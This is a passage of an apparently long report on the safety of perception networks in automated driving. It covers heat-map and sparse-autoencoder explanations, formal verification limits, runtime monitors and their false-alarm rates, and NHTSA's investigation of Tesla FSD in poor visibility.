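Parts of the image that were visible whenever the detector succeeded get high totals. The map might show that the woman's legs mattered, or that the stripes of the crossing did. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) used 2,000 masks for each map. D-RISE needs only the network's inputs and outputs, while methods such as Grad-CAM calculate their maps from its internal values.

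A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would alter the output. The mechanism parity measure for simulators relies on such changes, but a search that may alter any pixel can produce an image no camera would record. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) therefore edited whole objects and kept the car's recent motion and route unchanged. When they turned a green traffic light red, the driving model's planned path changed from moving forward to a full stop. Adding a stop sign to another scene shortened the planned path.

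Concept methods test whether a network uses a concept that people have a name for. An engineer might use TCAV, the best known of these methods, to check whether a pedestrian detector relies on crossing stripes. The engineer collects images with and without stripes and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal values for the two sets, which yields a direction that represents stripes. The engineer then shifts the internal values for pedestrian images slightly in that direction and counts how often the pedestrian score rises. These methods work only for concepts that someone thinks to test.

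Feature analysis extracts the features first and leaves the naming until later. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the internal values x as a mixture of learned patterns:

x ≈ D · z

The columns of D are the patterns, and z holds the strength of each, with most strengths forced to zero. Researchers name a pattern by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) reports that one driving model has a pattern for yellow road markings at left turns. Such a name is a guess about what the pattern responds to. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of example images may not establish that a pattern influences the output, so researchers also switch patterns off or turn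 them up and rerun the model.

### Heat maps under test

People used to judge heat maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks, which *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) summarises. One compares a trained network's heat map with that of an untrained network with random parameters, and the other with that of a network trained on shuffled labels. If the maps look much the same, they can't be describing what the trained network learned. Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backprop, a popular method that draws crisp outlines of objects, failed because its maps did not depend on the parameters of the network's higher layers.

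Passing is only weak evidence that a map reflects what the network uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a later benchmark in which researchers deleted the pixels that the maps ranked highest and retrained the network on the rest. Several methods did little better than a random ranking. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites driving research in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy had never used, giving people a "false sense of security".

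Florez-Zela's audit, published in October 2026, is the most relevant recent test. It used YOLOv8s, a standard detector, on two collections of street video called PIE and JAAD. For each detected pedestrian, software blacked out the pixels in order of their supposed importance and recorded the detector's response. If the map is faithful, the response collapses quickly and the area under its curve is small:

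| Detector's confidence in the pedestrian | Area, PIE | Area, JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Middle third | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Highest third | 0.200 | 0.161 |

The maps score as most faithful for the pedestrians that the detector barely found, mostly because a weak response starts low and its curve encloses little area whatever the map looks like. The area correlated with the starting response at 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. When Florez-Zela compared only pedestrians with similar starting responses, the maps were still less faithful in PIE than in JAAD over the middle of the range. A developer who has checked heat maps on one set of recordings therefore can't assume that they are equally trustworthy on another.

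The audit also exposes a more basic limit: D-RISE explains only detections, so it produced no heat maps for the pedestrians the detector missed. These misses are what a safety engineer most wants explained. Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each collection and accepted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, but the detector still failed to match 27% of the pedestrians in PIE and 21% in JAAD. Some of them may have had a badly placed box, since a match required an overlap of one half.

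Heat maps are better suited to errors in which the detector reports something. In one example from *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024), a detector labelled a horse as a bird, and the heat map marked both the animal's body and a tree outside the box as contributing to the error. Developers may also be able to choose networks that are easier to explain. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vehicle AI, found that pruning a network, which removes many of its connections, mostly made its heat maps more faithful.

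### Inside three driving models

Motzkus and Bernhard analysed two models, iPAD and GTRS, which propose many paths and score each one. When they removed the rear camera's image from iPAD, the internal features did not change, which suggests that the model had learned to ignore that camera. GTRS scores each path separately on criteria such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. A feature that responded to a close car ahead also influenced the traffic-light score. The model had apparently learned that cars ahead often stop at lights, so it might do worse at a red light where no other car is waiting.

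A tester could have discovered the unused camera by blanking it and comparing the planned paths, as other researchers had done with the planners on nuScenes. The traffic-light shortcut better shows the value of explaining the network, because few testers would think to vary the car ahead when testing the response to lights. Once they have the idea, a simple test is to erase the car from recorded scenes at red lights and count how often the model plans to drive on. The shortcut remains unconfirmed until somebody does this.

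Motzkus and Bernhard also tried a repair. They switched off three features in GTRS and scored its plans again, without retraining:

| Score (higher is better) | Features on | Features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions it would have caused | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

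The original model scored 0.524, and inserting the autoencoder lowered that score, so the repaired model's gain over the original is about 0.07 rather than 0.10. The repaired model is also more cautious. More importantly, Motzkus and Bernhard chose one feature because it lowered several scores and the other two because they correlated with the first. They did not establish what any of the three represented, so the repair worked without an explanation in the ordinary sense. A larger autoencoder with nothing switched off scored 0.552, above the original model, which makes it harder to credit the whole improvement to switching off the three features. Switching off three random features would be a useful comparison.

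Gagvani and colleagues built a smaller model with one front camera and trained it on Waymo data. Its features fell into four groups that matched the route instruction (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy. This accuracy is less impressive because the instruction is one of the model's inputs. The camera image, alone or combined with the other inputs, accounted for only about a third of the variation in the features. The rest came from the route and the car's recent motion.

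Gagvani and colleagues then compared how strongly each feature responded when they added a pedestrian or a stop sign, or turned a light red, with how much the car braked when they turned the feature up by hand. If these features drive the decision to stop, the two measurements should agree. They had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.17. An engineer who finds a "stop sign feature" in this model has therefore learned rather little about what makes the car stop. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the scene do not have a clear effect on braking, and that all their tests used recordings.

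### Whether explanations help people find faults

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped engineers find faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately training networks to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In a blinded study, 200 people then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw heat maps, others saw concept scores or the most influential training images, and a control group saw only the model's predictions.

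None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about a possible false cue. Among people who had been warned, only concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible. In separate computer experiments, heat maps also produced false alarms, making networks that did not rely on the planted cue look as if they did. The study used images of dogs and X-rays rather than road scenes, and it predates sparse autoencoders for driving. But its central problem applies directly to road scenes, where the dangerous cue is usually one that nobody suspects.

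After finding failures, engineers also need to sort them by cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) proposed grouping failed images by the network's internal heat maps, so that an engineer could recognise each group's cause from a few images. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) proposed grouping the images by appearance instead, without using the network's internals. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 variants on six networks, most of them for automotive tasks such as steering and detecting a drowsy driver. They planted known causes of failure and measured purity, the share of images in a group that have the same cause.

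Grouping images by appearance produced the purest groups. Its variants had a median purity of 80% when the engineers did not retrain the feature extractor, and the best reached about 95%. Variants that used heat maps or compressed versions of the images had a median of 65%, and none exceeded 70%. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which part of an image drove the output, so two blurred faces end up in different groups if the network responded to the mouth in one and the eyes in the other. Many of the planted causes, including blur, noise and darkness, affected the whole image, which probably favoured grouping by appearance. Heat maps might do better on failures caused by a particular object.

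No published experiment appears to have compared how long engineers take to find or repair a perception fault in a driving system when they have explanations of the network and when they don't. This is surprising because papers on explanation often give debugging as their purpose.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification opens the network in a different way, by proving something from its parameters. Take an image x in which the detector finds a pedestrian. A typical statement is that for every image x′ with

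|x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

the detector still finds that pedestrian.

To prove it, a tool calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool passes such ranges from layer to layer, but they widen along the way and may end up too wide to rule out a miss. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, keeps them narrower by using sloping bounds instead of fixed ones, and splits a hard problem into smaller cases. The result is a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

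A proof covers far more images than any test could. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the proof covers all 3⁸¹¹², or about 10³⁸⁷⁰, possible images. But these all look the same to a person, and the proof does not extend to the next video frame, in which the woman has taken another step.

Formal verification of object detectors currently handles images about 52 pixels wide. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a shrunken version of YOLOv2 for images of that size, for which tools had to prove that one box kept its object under small pixel changes. The detector in Florez-Zela's audit received images with about 150 times as many pixels. *LipSSD* (2026) reports that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection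 models and datasets, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem.

Proofs also depend on the software that produces them. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many tools analyse networks as if they used exact numbers, while real networks run on rounded ones. Until 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so contradictory answers to the same question could in principle both have counted as correct. The organisers have tightened this tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to a boundary can still depend on how a particular computer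 runs the network.

### Why "contains a pedestrian" resists formal statement

A safety engineer would much prefer to prove that the detector outputs a box for every image that contains a pedestrian within 30 metres, but this requires a mathematical definition of those images. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that every grid of pixel values is an image, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones. Defining a pedestrian by body parts does not help. Parts can be hidden, as legs are by a long coat, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that legs, a torso, arms and a head are each as hard to specify as the pedestrian.

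Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing definition. *CAMUS* includes a simulator in the proof, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when someone places a pedestrian in the scene. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a network that turns scene parameters into images, and proves statements about ranges of those parameters. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) takes an Audi network that computes the next point for a car to steer towards, and trains an extra component, attached near the network's output, to recognise the relevant property of the scene.

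*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a separate network g to recognise stop signs. The statement to prove is then roughly

if g(x) = "stop sign", the driving network brakes

This is precise enough for a tool to check. But if g misses a faded sign, the statement's condition is not met, so the statement is true for that image whatever the car does. The paper advises training g on different data from the driving network so that they do not share systematic errors (common-cause failure). With a simulator or an image generator, the proof holds only for the images it can produce, and the developer still has to argue that real streets look like those images.

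The methods that can cope with large image networks also leave out time, because they treat each classification on its own. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that many of the properties that matter for driving extend over time, such as an object continuing to exist while something hides it.

### What explanation could add to a safety claim

The best argument for explaining the network is that an explanation could extend a claim from tested cases to untested ones. If engineers could show that a detector responds to the shape of a body and ignores the stripes of the crossing, tests at marked crossings would also be evidence about unmarked ones. This step is hard to justify from behavioural evidence alone whenever the developer can't sample real driving at random. But engineers derive the explanation from a sample of images too, and Florez-Zela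 found that the faithfulness of heat maps can change from one collection of images to another. An explanation can still give engineers a specific prediction they can test with a few hundred edited images. If the stripes don't matter, painting them out should not change what the detector finds.

Explaining the network could also show whether a repair removed the cause of a failure. If engineers retrain a network that missed people in dark coats, and it now detects them in all the images that used to fail, it may have learned to detect people in dark coats or only to recognise the street. The engineers already have a specific suspicion to check, which is the situation in which Adebayo and colleagues found that concept scores helped. Testing the network on footage of dark coats on other streets would answer the same question without examining its internals, if the developer can get the footage.

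The traceability argument is that explaining a network helps trace failures after they happen. Pavlitska and colleagues say that a lack of explainability is not directly hazardous, but that it limits safety validation and lets an attacker cause misclassifications that nobody can trace. Abrecht and colleagues argue that different causes may need different remedies. But choosing a remedy mainly requires knowing the engineering cause of a failure, and in the comparison by Attaoui and colleagues, grouping failed images by appearance separated the causes better than grouping them by heat map.

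### Human drivers, medicines and the cost of waiting

Opponents of an explanation requirement point out that explanations can be wrong and still persuade. A reviewer who sees a heat map highlighting a pedestrian may ask for fewer tests, and would then be worse off than a reviewer who had received no explanation. The evidence on false alarms and road edges supports them, but it doesn't rule out using explanations. It suggests that reviewers should give an explanation credit only for predictions that later tests have confirmed.

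Their comparison with licensed human drivers is weaker. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes. Under the 3/p rule, 40 faultless minutes support only the claim that the candidate fails at most once every 13 minutes, so the examiner is clearly relying on a century of experience with other drivers. Human drivers have roughly the same eyes and brains, and their weaknesses are well known. They see poorly in the dark, overlook motorcycles, and react slowly when drunk or tired. Headlights, alcohol limits and compulsory rest breaks address these shared weaknesses.

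Little of this knowledge applies to a network. It doesn't get drunk or tired, but it may detect a pedestrian in one frame and miss them in a nearly identical one, or fail an easy merge after passing a harder one, and no examiner would think to check for either. The short test is enough for people because so much is already known about them, so it would be a poor model for licensing a network.

A large fleet, however, can supply evidence that no individual human could. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, and Waymo's 200 million miles equal nearly 280 such lifetimes. The software changed along the way, so these miles are not the record of a single driver, as they would be if all the cars had run the same software. Cars that run the same software also share its weaknesses, so a fault that would affect one human driver affects the entire fleet on the same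 day.

Medicine is a better precedent for relying on outcomes. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. It was reasonable for patients to take it in the meantime. But thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany as a sedative in 1957, seemed safe in the adults who took it and severely harmed thousands of unborn children. Nobody had tested it in pregnancy, which was the equivalent of a slice missing from a test set. Drug regulators now ask for more than outcomes. Companies also study how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, partly to predict which other drugs will interact with it, since no trial can include every combination. This partial explanation helps them choose further tests and cover cases that trials leave out. It works because human bodies share much of their chemistry, whereas driving networks have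 no common machinery that is understood as well.

Finally, requiring a full explanation would keep useful systems off the road. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would prevent about two deaths in every billion miles. Nobody can fully explain a network of realistic size, so the requirement would in effect ban deep learning from perception. The same problem arises with language models, and Anthropic's interpretability team reported in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

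This argument seems decisive against requiring a full explanation. It is much weaker against asking for a partial one, such as evidence that a detector does not depend on crossing stripes. It also depends on the fleet really being safer. A long record can show this for the streets and software it covers, but a developer about to enter a new city with a retrained network has a much thinner record, and more reason to find out which cues the network uses.

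## Monitoring perception while the vehicle drives

The last premise of the safety argument is that the system detects in time when conditions differ from those tested. This is the task of a runtime monitor, which checks during driving whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD and whether perception is still reliable.

The two checks can disagree. Waymo's Californian ODD includes all fog, so an ODD check would never stop a car for fog, even if its cameras recorded only grey. A car just outside its mapped area would fail the ODD check, though its images may be excellent. After an alarm, a Level 4 car has to slow down or bring itself to a safe stop, while a Level 2 car has to warn its driver. Both take time, so even a correct alarm is almost useless one second before impact.

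### Weather checks and confidence scores

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the ODD. In their valet-parking study, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance classify ambient light of at least 107.5 lux as sunlight and anything from 0.0011 up to 10.8 lux as twilight. A few lines of ordinary code can compare a light sensor's reading with these limits, and an engineer can check that code by reading it. Fog is harder to monitor because a car generally has to estimate visibility from the same camera or lidar data that the fog degrades.

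The monitor can also reuse earlier test results. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The network combines test findings about failures in known conditions with the car's observations on the road.

Another monitor design relies on the detector's confidence scores. It handles the most dangerous error badly, because a missed pedestrian may have no bounding box and therefore no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested it on a lidar detector, treating a scan as suspicious if its highest confidence score was low. When they compared scans in which the detector had missed an object with scans in which it had not, the monitor rated the first kind as more suspicious 44% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Yatbaz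 and colleagues suggest that scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to get a high score.

Engineers can get a better estimate of uncertainty by running the network several times on the same image. In Monte Carlo dropout, each run switches off a different random selection of neurons, and the spread of the outputs measures the uncertainty. If the network detects a woman at a dark crossing in 12 of 20 runs, the disagreement is a clear warning. But if it misses her in all 20, the runs agree and the method reports low uncertainty.

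### Unfamiliar scenes and conflicting sensors

Out-of-distribution detectors check whether a new image resembles the training data. One common method stores the network's internal values for the training images and raises an alarm when the values for a new image are far from all the stored values.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether such methods can predict that a detector will miss a person. They used each monitor to reject suspicious images, then measured the share of people in the accepted images that the detector had found. Without a monitor, it found 64.3%. Three methods for detecting unfamiliar input, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, raised this only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The detector may miss someone in a familiar scene, such as a crowded pavement, and an unfamiliar sight, such as a bus in an unusual colour, can be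 harmless.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the detector's actual misses. It compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two don't match. This greatly increased the share of people detected in images the monitor accepted, to 84.5%, but the detector still missed about 15 in every 100 people in those images.

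The trained monitor's advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar images. Across six collections that included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the share averaged 34.2% with the trained monitor and 32.8% with the best of the three older methods. For bad weather alone, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%. The images were everyday photographs and artwork, not recordings from a car, but a monitor that works less well on unfamiliar images is not well suited to detecting them.

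A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare their outputs. If lidar detects an upright shape at the kerb and the camera network detects nothing there, the monitor can raise an alarm even though each output looks normal on its own. It can't determine which sensor is right, and it raises no alarm when both fail together. Yatbaz and colleagues add that installing extra sensors purely for monitoring is not always cost-effective.

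### From one frame to an hour of driving

Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor, TRIM, reads the internal values of the lidar detector over several successive scans. They tested it on nuScenes, where people had labelled two scans per second. In 15% of the test scans, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Engineers can make the monitor more or less sensitive, with these results:

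| Missed alarms (share of scans with a missed object) | False alarms (share of scans without one) | False alarms per hour at two scans per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | about 1,460 |
| 20% | 50.2% | about 3,060 |
| 10% | 64.2% | about 3,920 |
| 5% | 75.9% | about 4,630 |

The last column assumes an hour of driving like the test set. Even at the least sensitive of these settings, a false alarm would occur every two or three seconds, and only about 27% of alarms would be correct. A car could not stop or warn its driver that often. Some of the missed objects were probably harmless, so a monitor limited to dangerous misses might raise fewer alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supporting signal that needs little computation, not as a safety guarantee on its own.

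A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per frame can still raise false alarms too often. If a camera records ten frames per second, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame checks 36,000 frames an hour and raises 36 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. To average one false alarm in ten hours, it would need a rate of one in 360,000 frames.

Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by much less than it would if they were independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and whatever caused a false alarm in one is usually still there in the next. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³ per frame, or about one in 28,000 hours. If each false alarm instead has a 90% chance of another one straight after it, the 36 false alarms an hour come in about 3.6 bursts, averaging ten frames each. About 81% of these bursts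 (0.9²) last at least three frames, which leaves about three false alarms an hour.

Waiting for 20 alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every two hours, but it would delay every correct alarm by 1.9 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 26 metres in that time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the same trade-off for monitors of predicted paths, where stricter control of false alarms often slows detection.

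False alarms are a bigger problem when real failures are rare. If perception fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor raises three false alarms an hour, only about one alarm in 3,000 is real. A human driver will soon ignore them, which Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue. A robotaxi may instead stop needlessly in traffic at each false alarm.

### Rules that a person can read

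An alarm is easier to act on if an engineer can tell what set it off. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor for this purpose from fuzzy rules, which can be partly met. They ran a widely used detector, YOLOv5, on a public set of driving images and recorded whether it missed anything in each one. They described each image by its weather, road type and time of day, and by five measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast.

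An algorithm then sorted the images into groups with similar conditions, each represented by a typical example p. An image with conditions o belongs to a group to the degree

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ² measures how spread out the group is. The degree is 1 for conditions identical to the typical example and falls gradually as they become less alike. Each group provides a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to be reliable", or unreliable.

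The algorithm produced ten groups from 6,127 images and marked two as unreliable. One contained very dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The other contained images of city streets on overcast days, with particular values for brightness, contrast and clearness. Salvi and colleagues wrote both into an ODD description as exclusions, following ISO 34503. A reviewer can look at the typical image for each rule and dispute the rule, which is an advantage at the design stage. But an engineer can't tell from the rule why the detector is unreliable on an overcast street with a brightness of 111.2.

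Salvi and colleagues also used the groups in a sample safety case for a stopped car ahead. They assumed a speed of 40 km/h and one stopped car every 500 metres, so the vehicle would meet 80 an hour. For the permitted conditions, they put the chance of a hazardous miss at 23% per frame, including an allowance for sampling error, and assumed that every such miss causes a crash, which gives about 18 crashes an hour.

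The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. As described, the system's tracker loses a car only after nine misses in a row, and a crash requires five more. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. The true risk is between these extremes and depends on how long misses last, which separate images can't show.

They then compared the fuzzy rules with other monitors on new images from within the restricted ODD. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores:

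| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 40% | 43% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

Only about ten images contained a hazardous miss, so the figures in the middle column are very rough. Still, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 77% of images should catch about 77% of the hazards, and the neural network did little better. The fuzzy monitor rarely raised an alarm, so it raised few false ones, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the restricted ODD, which already excluded the conditions they knew to be bad. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the rules are more useful for defining an ODD than for monitoring a car inside it.

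### Uncertainty combined with causes

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty may not reflect how little training data it had for the present conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance try to correct this by turning the fault tree for their valet-parking system into a Bayesian network, with each event in the tree as a variable. Where several causes must occur together, the model multiplies their probabilities, and where any one is enough, it calculates the probability that at least one occurs. They add variables for how completely the training data cover the relevant scenarios, the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, and the adequacy of the tests. As the car drives, software enters the observed conditions, such as rain, and updates the probability that the detector is working correctly.

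An example with invented numbers shows what this adds. Assume that the detector's output is steady under dropout, and that in this case it misses a pedestrian 1% of the time in scenes that its training data covered well and 10% of the time in other scenes. On a clear day, 95% of scenes are well covered, so the chance of a miss is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

In dense fog only 20% are well covered, and the chance rises to

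0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%

The dropout result is the same in both cases, but the estimated risk is nearly six times as high in fog. An engineer can also trace the increase to the shortage of foggy training scenes.

The result depends on probabilities that experts initially supply and developers can later refine with data from simulation or operation. Multiplying the probabilities of joint causes also leaves out common-cause failures. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance offer a proof of concept and have not yet shown that the combined estimate gives better alarms on the road than dropout alone.

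### Does a monitor only move the problem?

A developer can use readable rules to identify the conditions in which an opaque network fails, but not to learn how it fails. If the rules mark a detector as unreliable on dark city streets, the developer can keep the car off those streets without knowing what happens inside the network. The rules don't help when the detector misses a pedestrian in conditions marked as reliable, or when it loses an object between two nearly identical frames, because the listed conditions are the same in both frames.

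The rules are also only as transparent as their inputs. The fuzzy-rule study used labels for weather, road type and time of day that people had attached to the images. A moving car would need software to supply such labels, and for weather that software might well be another neural network.

The objection applies more directly to monitors that are themselves neural networks. Developers have to test them for weak slices, distribution shift and unexplained failures, just as they test the detector. Retraining the detector may also change the internal values that a monitor such as TRIM reads, so developers have to check the monitor again and may have to retrain it.

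A monitor can still reduce the testing needed. If it catches all of about 30 detector failures in a test, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of such failures. Catching 90% of failures would cut the rate of unnoticed failures to a tenth of the detector's failure rate. Showing the same improvement in the detector itself would take a far larger test programme.

The weak point is the choice of those 30 failures, which have to represent the failures that will occur in service, including ones nobody noticed at the time. The monitor also must not share the detector's weaknesses. TRIM is at a disadvantage here because it depends on the detector's own internal values. If a pedestrian barely affects those values, TRIM has little information for detecting the failure. A monitor that uses a different sensor or a separately trained network should share fewer of the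 detector's weaknesses, although the results on unfamiliar images show that a second network doesn't guarantee this. None of the published monitors described here comes close to catching 90% of failures at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Robotaxi companies may have much better monitors, but they don't appear to publish the alarm rates.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

US regulators are investigating a monitor already in very wide use, in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closes the first stage of the investigation, states that FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead.

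Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. As part of the change, it developed a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that should recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and warn the driver. Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes and estimated that it covered 2.4 million vehicles. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either detected no degradation or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the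 monitor gave no useful warning when perception failed.

A human driver can serve as a fallback only if the warning comes early enough to act on. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres per second and needs about 55 metres to stop under hard braking. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 97 metres before stopping, so the alert has to come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, may brake without an alert, but relying heavily on the system makes that less likely.

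The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the federal reporting rules on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD in use, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A crash rate also can't be calculated without the distance driven in poor visibility, so these crashes are better evidence of how the monitor fails than of how often it does.

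On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines the alleged defect as the system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The letter adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they were responsible for intervening.

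Many of the questions would suit any runtime monitor. NHTSA asks Tesla for:

- the time from when an obscured view first appears to its detection, the alert and any handover to the driver
- the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct silences for two versions of the system
- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise
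- any changes that reduced false alarms and needless slowing, and what they did to the rate of missed alarms

Almost everything the letter requests concerns behaviour and data. It also requests a detailed description of the software logic that detects poor visibility, but not an explanation of how the perception network reaches its outputs.

In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any study of the effect on drivers. The agency also wants everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence that radar would have prevented the crashes.

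Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA quotes much bolder statements, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". In April 2025, Tesla said that a new technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim.

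A monitor can use conflicts between sensors as information, whereas a camera-only car has to detect image degradation from the degraded images themselves. Musk argues against radar on the grounds that conflicting sensors confuse the system and create more risk than a single kind of sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article from a Chinese car-news account that is labelled as AI-generated, repeats this argument. The concern is reasonable, because an extra sensor brings its own false alarms.

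Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. By early December, the case appears to have neither closed nor led to a recall, and 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as current. Meanwhile, Tesla has put cars into service in which no driver could respond to an alert. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that a small number of Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals, began commercial operation in Austin, Texas, on 3 September.

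## Crash rates, recalls and investigations of vehicles in service

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. These comparisons measure harm on real streets, which test sets and simulators can only approximate. Recalls and official investigations of the same fleets show how individual failures happened, where the causes have been explained.

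### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Robotaxi companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Until 2025, an American company had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, whereas about half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, tried to make the two sets of reports comparable.

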